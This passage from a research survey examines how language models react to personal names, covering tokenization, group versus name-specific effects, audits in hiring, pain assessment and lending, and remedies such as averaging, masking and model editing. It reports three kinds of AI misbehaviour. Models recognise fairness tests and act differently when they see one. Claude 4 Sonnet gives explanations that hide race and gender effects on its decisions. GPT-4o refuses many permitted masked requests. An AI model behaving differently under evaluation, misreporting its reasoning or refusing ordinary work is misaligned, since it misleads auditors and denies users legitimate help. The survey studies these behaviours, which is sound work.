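The table shows the score for the single-token name minus the score for the split name. For patients, a higher score means greater concern about their health. The last column repeats the measurement at the model's output.

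| Judgement | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship applicant's promise | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Job applicant's competence | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Concern about a patient | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Borrower's trustworthiness | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

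The averages at the intermediate layer are all positive, but more than 90% of each comes from Qwen. At the output, the single-token names no longer had an advantage for fellowships, and the difference reversed for jobs and patients. In a wider test of eight models, 23 of the 32 averages were positive at the intermediate layer, but 22 of the 32 were negative at the output. An internal difference therefore poorly predicts which name will get the more favourable adjective.

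Further training can change a name's effect. The base version of Qwen3-4B had a large gap for patients (1.539) and almost none for fellowships (0.002). After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the gap was −0.056 for patients and 0.326 for fellowships. Both versions use the same tokenizer and split every name the same way, so splitting alone can't determine which judgements a name affects.

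NameTrace also tested whether the vector at a name's position can influence a later decision. The model had to choose between two candidates with identical records. The researchers shifted one name's vector in the direction of favourable adjectives and the other's in the opposite direction, then swapped the shifts. Swapping them changed the probability of choosing a given candidate by about 0.15 in Qwen and Llama and 0.09 in Ministral. In Qwen and Llama, shifts in unrelated or random directions had less effect. In Ministral, this difference was clearest at a slightly earlier layer.

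Changing only the name's vector altered a choice the model made later in the text, which is direct evidence for part of the mechanism. But the researchers chose the size of the changes, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting a name causes a shift of that size, or any shift at all.

Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they can't show splitting is the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each name appeared in the models' training text. Matching names by their frequency among Florida voters doesn't solve this. Tokenizers give tokens to strings that are common in text, so if two names are equally common among voters, the one with its own token has probably appeared in text more often. Virginia, for example, is also the name of a state. The gap between single-token and split names may therefore be partly or entirely due to how often the models saw each name in training.

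### Shortcuts, associations and general sensitivity

Researchers often conclude from name swaps that a model relies on "surface" features of the text. This conclusion can mean that the model has learned a shortcut, has stored an association, or is sensitive to any change in its input.

A model can learn a shortcut that relies on the name instead of the evidence the task calls for, as when BERT answered that Daniel Ceccaldi speaks Italian. The shortcut persists because it usually gives the right answer: people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. A tester who knows the shortcut can predict which names will produce a wrong answer and what that answer will be.

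A stored association is information that a model links to a name whether or not the task needs it, such as "Trump" for "Donald". The association can also be with part of a name, such as the "To" in Tobey. Its effects should recur when the same name appears in similar sentences, and they should differ between models trained on different text. A model can store an association without using it, which may explain the differences that NameTrace found inside the models but not in their output. When using an association helps with a task, the association can become a shortcut.

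If the cause is general sensitivity, the name plays no special role. Any change to the input slightly alters the numbers the model computes, and the output changes wherever a decision was close. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), five small models chose which of two first names best fitted a sentence. The order of the options mattered most. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the name listed first were between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. More popular names also had an advantage, while token count made no visible difference. Similarly, paraphrasing a sentence in a medical question changed DeepSeek-R1's answers about as often as changing the patient's gender did.

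The grammar corrector's behaviour looks most like general sensitivity. Different names caused errors in different sentences, hardly any name was harmful overall, and token count made no difference. It is also hard to think of a shortcut that would link "Oman" to "rely". Still, this evidence is indirect, because an association that matters only in certain sentences would produce a similar pattern.

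A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by making other harmless changes to the same sentences, such as replacing "merely" with "largely", and recording the probabilities of the corrector's two most likely outputs. If these changes altered the output as often as new names did, and mainly in sentences where the two probabilities were close, general sensitivity would be the better explanation. If names altered the output much more often, or did so even when the first output had been far more probable than the second, the more likely cause would be something the model had learned about the names.

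## Is the system reacting to a demographic group or to one particular name?

Suppose a hiring system lowers an applicant's score when her name changes from Emily to Lakisha. It may give lower scores to applicants with any name associated with Black women, which is a *group effect*. It may react to Lakisha but not to Tamika, which is a *name-specific effect*. It may react to Lakisha only on this résumé, which is an interaction between the name and the text. Or the difference may be noise.

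The earlier equation for a text, a name and their interaction therefore needs two more terms, the group effect G and the noise of a single run, e:

score = aₜ + G + bₙ + cₜₙ + e

The name's own effect, bₙ, is now how far it departs from the average for its group.

Testing several names from each group separates the effect of the group from the effect of a particular name. With only one name per group, the two effects always occur together, so more data on those names cannot separate them. Using each name in many texts separates its overall effect from effects that depend on the text, and rerunning the same text with the same name measures how much the output varies by chance.

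The table shows invented scores from three hiring systems, which shortlist anyone with 60 or more.

| System | Résumé | Sarah | Emma | Carl | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 55 |
| A | 2 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 65 |
| B | 1 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 1 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| C | 2 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 80 |

System A is unstable because changing the name on either résumé can change whether the applicant is shortlisted, but every name averages 60. The changes come from an interaction between name and résumé, or from noise if scores vary as much when the same inputs are rerun. System B always gives women two extra points, but this changes none of the decisions here. If applicants' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, those two points would change about 2% of decisions, always in women's favour.

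In system C, women's names also average two points more than men's, but only because Carl scores low. A tester who used Carl as the only man's name would find a four-point gap, and one who used David instead would find none.

The number of names also limits how precisely a test can measure a group effect. If results vary between names in the same group with a standard deviation of σ, and the test uses k names from each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of at least σ√(2/k). When σ is 2 points, this minimum is 2.8 points with one name per group, 1.3 with five and 0.4 with forty. Adding texts or runs doesn't lower it.

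### Gender in the earlier tests

In 2020, *What's in a Name?* tested BERT models by replacing women's names with other women's names and men's with other men's, apart from an occasional slip. Gender therefore can't explain the gaps it found of 22 points in grammar correction and 27 in coreference resolution. The paper didn't match names by ethnicity or national origin, so differences between those groups could have contributed.

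The demographic group associated with a name probably had little effect on grammar correction. The search for harmful first names found hardly any, and it should have found many if the corrector did badly with a whole group's names. Nobody ran a similar search for coreference resolution, and recognizers did worse with names from some countries, so origin may still affect coreference resolution.

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) did change the gender in *TextFlint*, their toolkit for robustness tests, by replacing the people's names in a text with women's names. Every system they tested lost about 10% in accuracy, both in coreference resolution and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the models failed to recognize the women's names, which may have been missing from the training data.

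If so, the unfamiliarity of the names caused the drop, and equally unfamiliar men's names would have caused one too. Another of their results fits this explanation. Eight models averaged 88.0% accuracy on sentence pairs containing women's pronouns and 86.0% on pairs containing men's. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different sentences, but it gives no sign that the models had general trouble with texts about women.

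### One name that looked like a group effect

Young and Matthews tested whether language models assess pain differently depending on the patient's race and sex. In the first part of their audit, four small models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller in six emergency cases, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine.

The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, with two names for each of the eight groups. For example, the White men were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and the Black women were named Lakisha Washington and Tamika Jefferson. Each model assessed every case five times under each name, and the researchers compared each patient with a White man on the same case and random seed.

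The model Gemma 3 gave all seven other groups slightly higher pain ratings than White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the pattern looked consistent, so Young and Matthews calculated the difference separately for each White man's name. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's and only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the audit had used Greg Baker alone, Gemma 3 would have seemed to rate White men's pain lower than every other group's.

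Even the reaction to Greg Baker may be due to chance. The name appeared in just 30 responses, and each served as the reference for seven other patients. Four ratings one point too low would produce the whole difference, since 4/30 is 0.133. Young and Matthews treat the reaction as a hypothesis and didn't test it formally.

Gemma 3 showed some sensitivity to names. With different random seeds, its pain rating changed in 13.0% of comparisons between a White man and another patient, and in 7.1% of reruns under the same name. But the medical case accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in the four models' pain ratings, far more than the patient's identity. Llama 3.2 gave each case a single rating, whoever the patient was. That rules out a group effect on those cases, but it is weak evidence about cases where the model's ratings vary.

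The second part covered 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning on or off. It added 50 cases that a clinical expert wrote for Q-Pain, an earlier collection, with ten first names per group. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this part remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When only names indicated race, 12 of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain gave Black patients higher pain ratings than White patients, but the median difference was 0.02 points.

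The results for opioids are less certain. For 9 of 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid, the data couldn't rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Ten names give a better estimate of a group's average than two, but each Q-Pain case used only one name from each group, so the Q-Pain results can't separate the effect of a name from its interaction with the case.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference. On the Q-Pain cases, one model recommended the high opioid dose for White men in 6% of responses, and another did so in 93%.

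### Unstable summaries that favour nobody

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared changing an applicant's name with rerunning the model on the same name. They assembled 1,073 artificial résumés from official US job descriptions and paired them with real job advertisements. Four models then summarized each applicant's suitability under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The names came from a list of 320 first names, 40 for each combination. The models wrote every summary twice, producing nearly a million summaries.

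The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to assess how well the applicant suited the job. On average, the groups' summaries differed in positivity by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a few summaries changed a lot with the name, mainly in the fourth sentence. For a chief executive's job, Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that scores how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

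To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers had two judge models score applicants from 1 to 10. The judges received the résumé itself, only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, or the whole summary. The table compares one résumé's scores under the eight names. The last column shows the share of name pairs that would receive different decisions with a pass mark of 6.

| Judge | Material | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Résumés with a gap of 2 or more | Different decisions |
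|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges scored résumés, some groups consistently did better than others. With only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant group differences and Gemma's were negligible, but individual scores varied more. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability". It resembles system A in the invented table, and a test that compared only group averages would miss it.

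The table doesn't give the same figures for eight summaries written under one name, so it doesn't show how much of the variation the names caused. The comparison with reruns suggests that a lot of it would have appeared even if the name had stayed the same. The researchers called a difference extreme if it was larger than 95% of the differences between two runs under the same name. Among the sets of summaries with an extreme difference between names, 72% to 88% also had an extreme difference between reruns, compared with about 20% of all sets.

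Part of that overlap arises because both comparisons use the same 16 summaries, two for each of eight names, so one odd summary can make both differences extreme. The overlap is still useful, because a company could run the system twice on each applicant under their own name and send the unstable cases to a person, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

The racial group of the names still mattered somewhat. For most models and measures, extreme differences were less common between two names from the same group than between two names from different groups. The number of letters in the names made no difference. So comparing names from different groups seems to increase the instability, even though no group consistently benefits from it.

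### Wide gaps and small group effects

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models artificial job applications, loan applications and medical cases under names from six groups. The 7,909 resulting decisions were unstable but did not favour any group, and the group effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

They first had to correct a mistake in their earlier draft, which compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two reruns. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, but a ratio of about 2.25 would be expected even if names had no effect, because for normally distributed scores the expected gap is 2.53 standard deviations among six scores and 1.13 between two.

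After the correction, two combinations of model, task and prompt still showed wider gaps than noise would explain, but the groups had no consistent order. The researchers don't rely much on these two results because the noise floors were unstable. In four hiring combinations, the gaps were no wider than noise would explain, yet some groups did consistently better. The researchers detected this by shuffling the group labels within each set of matched applications and checking how often the shuffled data looked as uneven as the real data. White men's names scored lowest in all four, but the effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between reruns.

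### Do associations with status affect decisions?

A model can associate a name with a group without treating that group differently. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with Chilean surnames, some of them strongly linked to the country's elite.

The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare names were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be rare. To measure the association, the study gave eight models only a person's surname and had them divide 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school. The models also scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under each surname.

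In the table, the association is how many more points elite surnames received than common surnames for high-status outcomes. The decision effect is the difference in applicants' scores, in standard deviations.

| Model | Association | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
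| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini had the strongest association but no measurable decision effect. The largest decision effect was in Llama, which had one of the weakest associations. Elite surnames received more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity doesn't explain the association. For five of the eight models, the data rule out a decision effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The two GPT models' results were too imprecise for that, and Llama's effect was close to the limit.

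Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Its better evidence is that several models had a strong association and almost no decision effect.

A model that can make an inference may not make it when allowed to decline. When Abdullah X gave the models that option, Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. Four other models declined every time, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen, which had both shown strong associations when forced to answer.

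Qwen also gave lower scores to applications with any surname. Compared with an application without a name, scores were 2.7 points lower with elite surnames, 3.3 lower with common ones and 5.8 lower with rare ones. Someone who compared only a named application with an unnamed one could have mistaken this for bias against one group.

The planned repeat runs, which would have measured the noise floor, exceeded the study's budget and didn't take place.

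### What else does a name indicate?

Even a clear difference between two lists of names doesn't show which property the system reacted to. When Morla and colleagues asked a model what the names in their study suggested, it identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class it inferred also varied with race. An apparent racial effect could be partly an effect of class, or of how familiar the names are. Names can also suggest age, religion and region. Even names matched for gender and ethnicity can differ in how they are tokenized.

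In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers treat names as clearer signs of group membership than they are. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. The name Kevin is associated with a lower social class in Germany. Many Chinese names don't indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Many people also change their names when they migrate or transition gender.

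One study compared the demographics that software inferred from names with what nearly 20,000 people, mostly authors in the United States, reported about themselves. The software misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. Non-binary people fare even worse because such tools usually have no category for them.

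This objection is most serious when researchers use names to guess the identity of real people. In a name-swap test, the applicant doesn't exist, so there is no true identity to get wrong, and the system's interpretation of the name is what matters. But testers usually pick names with strong associations, and Black and White parents in the United States often choose the same names. A lower score for DeShawn and Tamika shows how a system treats people with distinctively Black names, but it may treat Black people called Michael or Angela differently.

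The results also depend on how the tester samples names. Gautam and colleagues cite a century of Israeli records in which 2.9% of first names covered 91% of the population. If a tester draws names from such a list with equal probability, nearly all of them will be rare, and the average result will describe very few people. Weighting names by how many people have them gives a better estimate for the population, but makes the test less likely to find rare names that the system handles badly.

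### How researchers respond

Researchers most often respond by using more names. Another paper called *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) put 40 names into 42 prompts and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. According to Young and Matthews, the advice was consistently less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for those associated with Black women.

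Another response is to check how people perceive the names. Vohra and Ravikiran took 40 full names from a validated database, five for each of eight groups. The database's creators caution that names also carry other associations, such as how foreign they seem. Nghiem and colleagues gave men and women in the same racial group the same surname, so surnames couldn't cause a difference between them. Bhetwal and colleagues included age, gender and race in one statistical model to estimate how much each affected the choice of name.

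Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a placebo test, splitting names from a single group into made-up groups. Any difference between these groups must come from chance or from individual names, so it shows how large a false group effect the test can produce. When they compared the real groups, five recent models showed no significant differences in 36 planned comparisons covering hiring, lending and medical triage, after correction for multiple comparisons. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect was 0.049.

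The researchers nearly reported a false group effect themselves. When they reworded the instructions for part of the test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But the applications assigned to the Black applicants were weaker. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Choosing names carefully wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the difference came from aₜ, the quality of the text.

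Using more names also doesn't stop a model from recognizing the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request to rank four identical applications under names from different racial groups and asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether the models would treat the groups equally when the applicants' qualifications differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore varied the applications' quality and rotated the names among them, so that each group had the strong and weak applications equally often. The models then mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time.

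## What makes a system less sensitive to names?

*What's in a Name?* proposes a remedy called RESEMBLE, which runs each text again with a familiar name in place of the original and averages the predictions, without changing the model. Other remedies hide the name, tell the model to ignore it, or change how the model is trained. Some reduce differences between individual names, some reduce differences between groups, and a few do both.

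### Averaging over familiar names

RESEMBLE first runs a name tagger to find the name. It then rewrites the text with each of k familiar names, runs the model on every version, and gives each possible answer y the score

(1 − q) × P_T(y|x) + q × [P_T(y|x) × P(y|x₁) × … × P(y|xₖ)]^(1/(k+1))

Here x is the original text, x₁ to xₖ are the rewritten versions, and q is the tagger's confidence that it marked the name correctly. The bracketed part, with its exponent, is a geometric mean of the predictions. If the tagger is unsure, most of the weight stays on the original text. The scores are then scaled to add up to 1.

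P_T is a softened version of the model's prediction for the original text:

P_T(y|x) = P(y|x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y′|x)^(1/T)

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and a temperature (T) above 1 moves their probabilities closer together. *What's in a Name?* uses T = 2 and applies it only to the prediction for the original text.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 with the original name and 0.8 with one familiar name, and the tagger is 90% confident. Softening turns the 0.3 into 0.396, and the 0.7 for "no" into 0.604. The geometric means are √(0.396 × 0.8) = 0.563 for "yes" and √(0.604 × 0.2) = 0.348 for "no". The scores are then

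- yes: 0.1 × 0.396 + 0.9 × 0.563 = 0.546
- no: 0.1 × 0.604 + 0.9 × 0.348 = 0.374

After scaling, "yes" has a probability of 59%, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". If the tagger had been only 20% confident, "yes" would have had a probability of 44% and the answer would have stayed "no".

The table shows the results with one familiar name. The last row for each task gives the average with random names and the standard deviation in brackets.

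| Task | Names in the text | Plain system | RESEMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Original | 50.93 | 51.81 |
| | Worst case | 36.51 | 47.09 |
| | Best case | 58.32 | 55.38 |
| | Random | 49.96 (1.05) | 51.47 (0.70) |
| Coreference resolution | Original | 76.47 | 76.87 |
| | Worst case | 60.91 | 68.31 |
| | Best case | 87.85 | 82.6 |
| | Random | 76.37 (1.04) | 76.78 (0.75) |
| Paraphrase detection | Original | 84.80 | 85.16 |
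| | Worst case | 79.90 | 82.71 |
| | Best case | 90.03 | 86.91 |
| | Random | 85.53 (0.54) | 85.48 (0.50) |

The gap between the worst and best cases shrank from 22 points to 8 in grammar correction, from 27 to 14 in coreference resolution, and from 10 to 4 in paraphrase detection.

If the tagger is certain and there is one familiar name, the formula gives "yes" in a yes-or-no answer log-odds of L/4 + L₁/2, where L is the log-odds with the original name and L₁ the log-odds with the familiar one. The rewritten text is the same whatever name the original contained, so L₁ doesn't change when a tester swaps names. A swap that changes L by 1 therefore changes the final log-odds by only 1/4.

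Suppose the right answer is "yes" and L₁ is 1. A name with L = −1.5 that used to produce a wrong answer now produces the right one, because the combined log-odds are 0.125. This raises the worst-case score. If L₁ is −1 instead, a name with L = 1.5 that used to produce the right answer now produces a wrong one, because the combined log-odds are −0.125. This lowers the best-case score.

With the original names, such gains and losses mostly cancel out, and the score rises only slightly because the familiar name corrects slightly more answers than it makes wrong. The 0.88-point gain in grammar correction is smaller than the standard deviation across random names, although the 1.5-point gain with random names is more convincing. Paraphrase detection gained nothing with random names.

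The worst-case gains may overstate how much RESEMBLE helps. The paper apparently tested RESEMBLE on the worst-case and best-case sets built for the plain system. Names chosen because they cause errors in one system will usually cause fewer in another, even if it is equally fragile. A fairer test would search for the worst of 50 names for RESEMBLE itself. The smaller standard deviations with random names don't have this problem, but they are rough estimates because they come from only ten copies per task.

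A familiar name can also be a bad choice for a particular text. For paraphrase detection, RESEMBLE used Microsoft, the name that had made the detector fail on the sentences about Magner. Replacing Facebook with Microsoft could therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For coreference resolution, it used George Bush, the most frequent name in the training documents, which could cause confusion in a news report that already mentions him. For grammar correction, it used John for men and Patricia for women.

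With one familiar name, each text that contains a name needs two runs instead of one. Only 7.5% of the sentences in the grammar test mentioned a person, so total computation would rise by about 7.5%, plus the computation for the tagger. In the coreference test, where 60% of the documents qualified, it would rise by 60%. Three familiar names need four runs and did little better, with worst-case scores of 46.75 for grammar correction and 69.43 for coreference resolution. This is surprising, because three names should cut the influence of the original name to an eighth.

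RESEMBLE should reduce both name-specific and group effects, because it shrinks the original name's influence whatever the cause. The experiments show a reduction only in name-specific effects, because the swaps kept the person's gender. In grammar correction, John replaces men's names and Patricia replaces women's, so a difference between the two groups could remain.

### Voting

Many large language model services return only an answer, without probabilities to average, so users often run a prompt several times and take the most common answer. If every run uses the same name, this reduces random variation but not the effect of the name.

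Taking a majority vote over reruns can increase the effect of a name. Suppose a model outputs yes with probability 0.6 for one name and 0.4 for another. A majority vote over 11 runs gives yes 75% of the time for the first name and 25% for the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 50. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the vote gives yes almost every time for both names, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1. Voting therefore helps when most runs give the same answer under both names, and does harm when the name changes the majority answer.

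*Prompt Fairness* (2025) recommends voting over the system's answers to several paraphrases of the prompt. This should reduce errors that come from a particular combination of name and wording. But if the system does badly on a name or group with every wording, voting won't correct the errors.

A vote reduces the effect of the name only if it includes other names, as in the vote over ten favourable names that raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half the models in a committee give the same answer to every permitted version of a text, the committee's answer can't change. The same reasoning applies to names. Suppose a system without randomness runs each text with its original name and with ten fixed substitutes. The substitutes' answers don't depend on the original name, so on a yes-or-no question the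 original name can affect the result only when those answers split five to five. This lowers both name-specific and group effects, but it takes 11 runs.

Trying every possibility would take far more computation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this approach for multiple-choice questions, where averaging over every order of the options completely removes the effect of order. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and five in 120.

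A stable answer can still be wrong. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that repeated runs of one model can reason in different ways and still reach the same wrong answer. It proposes asking other models when there are signs of disagreement. This method beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 12 of 14 settings, none of which tested names.

### Masks and pseudonyms

Replacing the name in every text with the same pseudonym, and running only the changed version, keeps the original name from affecting the output. Masking does the same with a neutral placeholder. Both methods remove name-specific and group effects, as long as the program finds every name and nothing else in the text reveals the group.

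Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026) tested the effect of masking names on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 women's and 12 men's first names, all with the surname Sato. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. In a comparison of named and masked résumés, masking removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point advantage for women's names.

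That reduction was guaranteed because the masked versions for men and women were identical. The more informative results are that masking barely changed the average score and that the program found every name. Even at temperature 0, the identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time, so hiding names doesn't make a system consistent.

Masking also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced a private person's name, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to exclude the model from the masking results. An ordinary pseudonym might have avoided the refusals, but they didn't try one.

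Names are harder to find in other texts. In the earlier recognition tests, BERT missed far more of the Vietnamese names than of the common American ones. Masking names with such a tagger would protect some groups better than others and could create a new difference between groups.

Details other than names can also reveal a person's group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college alumni network to anonymized résumés. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole difference.

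Masking names also removes information that some tasks need. A coreference system uses the gender of a name to link it to "he" or "she". Each person needs a separate placeholder, or the system can't tell them apart. A grammar corrector sometimes needs a country's name to decide whether "the" belongs before it, and a system can't answer closed-book questions without the names. Masking works much better for résumés, where the name shouldn't matter.

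### Instructions to ignore the name

The easiest remedy to try is telling the model to ignore the name. In another part of the Japanese test, the researchers told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women's names fell by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. It shrank somewhat for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but grew for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

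Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to detailed advice on fair hiring. In simple tests, models given these instructions showed almost no racial or gender bias. But when the prompt also included a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Where differences appeared, they always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

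Instructions can therefore reduce group effects in one prompt and fail to do so in a slightly different one. Neither study measured differences between names within a group, so the studies provide no evidence that instructions reduce name-specific effects.

A detailed job description may make models less sensitive to names. The hiring prompts that Karvonen and Marks used typically lacked one. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 400 first names from five racial and ethnic groups, and reports little or no average bias when models match applicants against a clear job description. It also warns that finding no significant differences doesn't show that the models are neutral. A direct test would give the same résumés to the same models with and without the description.

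Asking for step-by-step reasoning isn't a dependable remedy either. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, it removed the racial gap that a company description had caused in three commercial models, but a gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

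In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning also gave little protection against typos, missing words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss of accuracy from 2.79 points to 2.38. They did not test name swaps, so this is only indirect evidence about names.

### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks also changed the numbers inside the model while it was running. They gave a model texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and averaged its internal vectors for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model represents race. They then adjusted every vector v in every layer:

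v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the group averages are 3 and −1, b is 1. The edit then sets every vector's value along that direction to 1 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They made a similar edit for gender.

The edit usually brought the difference in interview rates below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5. It also reduced the effect of the colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts. On a general knowledge test, the four edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

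Removing what a model represents along the directions for race and gender addresses group effects, but it leaves most of what distinguishes the names Lakisha and Tamika. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services don't have.

### Training on altered text

A developer can also train a model to be less sensitive to names. Subramanian and Roth tried this for coreference resolution, but they swapped names only in the test documents. In training, they altered the vectors that represent possible mentions of people and things. At each step, they calculated which small change to these vectors would increase the system's error the most, made that change, and trained the system to get the right answer anyway. The quantity they minimized was

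0.6 × (error with the normal vectors) + 0.4 × (error with the altered vectors)

This raised the score on documents with new names from 71.84 to 72.32 and on the original documents from 72.96 to 73.23, so the loss caused by new names shrank from 1.1 points to 0.9. The gains are tiny, and the researchers counted a difference as significant at p < 0.21, much looser than the usual 0.05. At best, the method slightly reduces name-specific effects. It didn't narrow the gender gap on a separate test of pronouns, where the score for women's pronouns was 0.93 times the score for men's both before and after.

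Qian and colleagues trained models on text rewritten to change a person's gender, race or age. They paid 524 people to help produce 98,583 rewritten passages, and used these to train a program that could rewrite much larger collections. They then used rewritten text to pretrain a version of RoBERTa, to fine-tune models for particular tasks, or both. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of training text stayed the same.

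The table shows how often the models' predictions changed, averaged over five tasks, when the program rewrote the test texts. It also shows how well the models did on six tasks with the original texts.

| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | Changed predictions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.66% | 84.29 |
| Original | Rewritten | 3.23% | 83.91 |
| Rewritten | Original | 3.57% | 84.65 |
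| Rewritten | Rewritten | 3.19% | 84.09 |

Using rewritten text at both stages cut the number of changed predictions by about a third with little loss of accuracy, but the results varied by task. When only the fine-tuning text was rewritten, the share of changed predictions fell from 7.60% to 3.22% for duplicate questions but rose from 4.03% to 6.45% on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

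The same program rewrote both the training and test texts, so the models may partly have learned to handle its style of rewriting. Most of the rewritten passages changed gender, often by altering pronouns and other words as well as names. The results therefore show less sensitivity to demographic wording in general, but they don't show whether a changed prediction came from the change of demographic group or from the specific names.

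The rewriting also introduced factual errors. In a passage about Queen Victoria, the program changed her to "King Victor" and made Albert the king's husband. The human rewriter also chose "King Victor", so the error came from the task, not the program. Such a passage can still teach a model how pronouns work, but it could also teach it false history. Qian and colleagues warn against using the method to train systems that detect misinformation. They suggest that a future version could recognize well-known people and leave them unchanged.

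Training may help even without swapped names, as it apparently did for the small Qwen model that withstood the renaming of television characters.

### Training for consistent answers

Modern chatbots go through a further training stage called *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to produce more like those that score well. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that this stage made a small Qwen model more helpful, but also made its answers depend more on the race and gender mentioned in the prompt.

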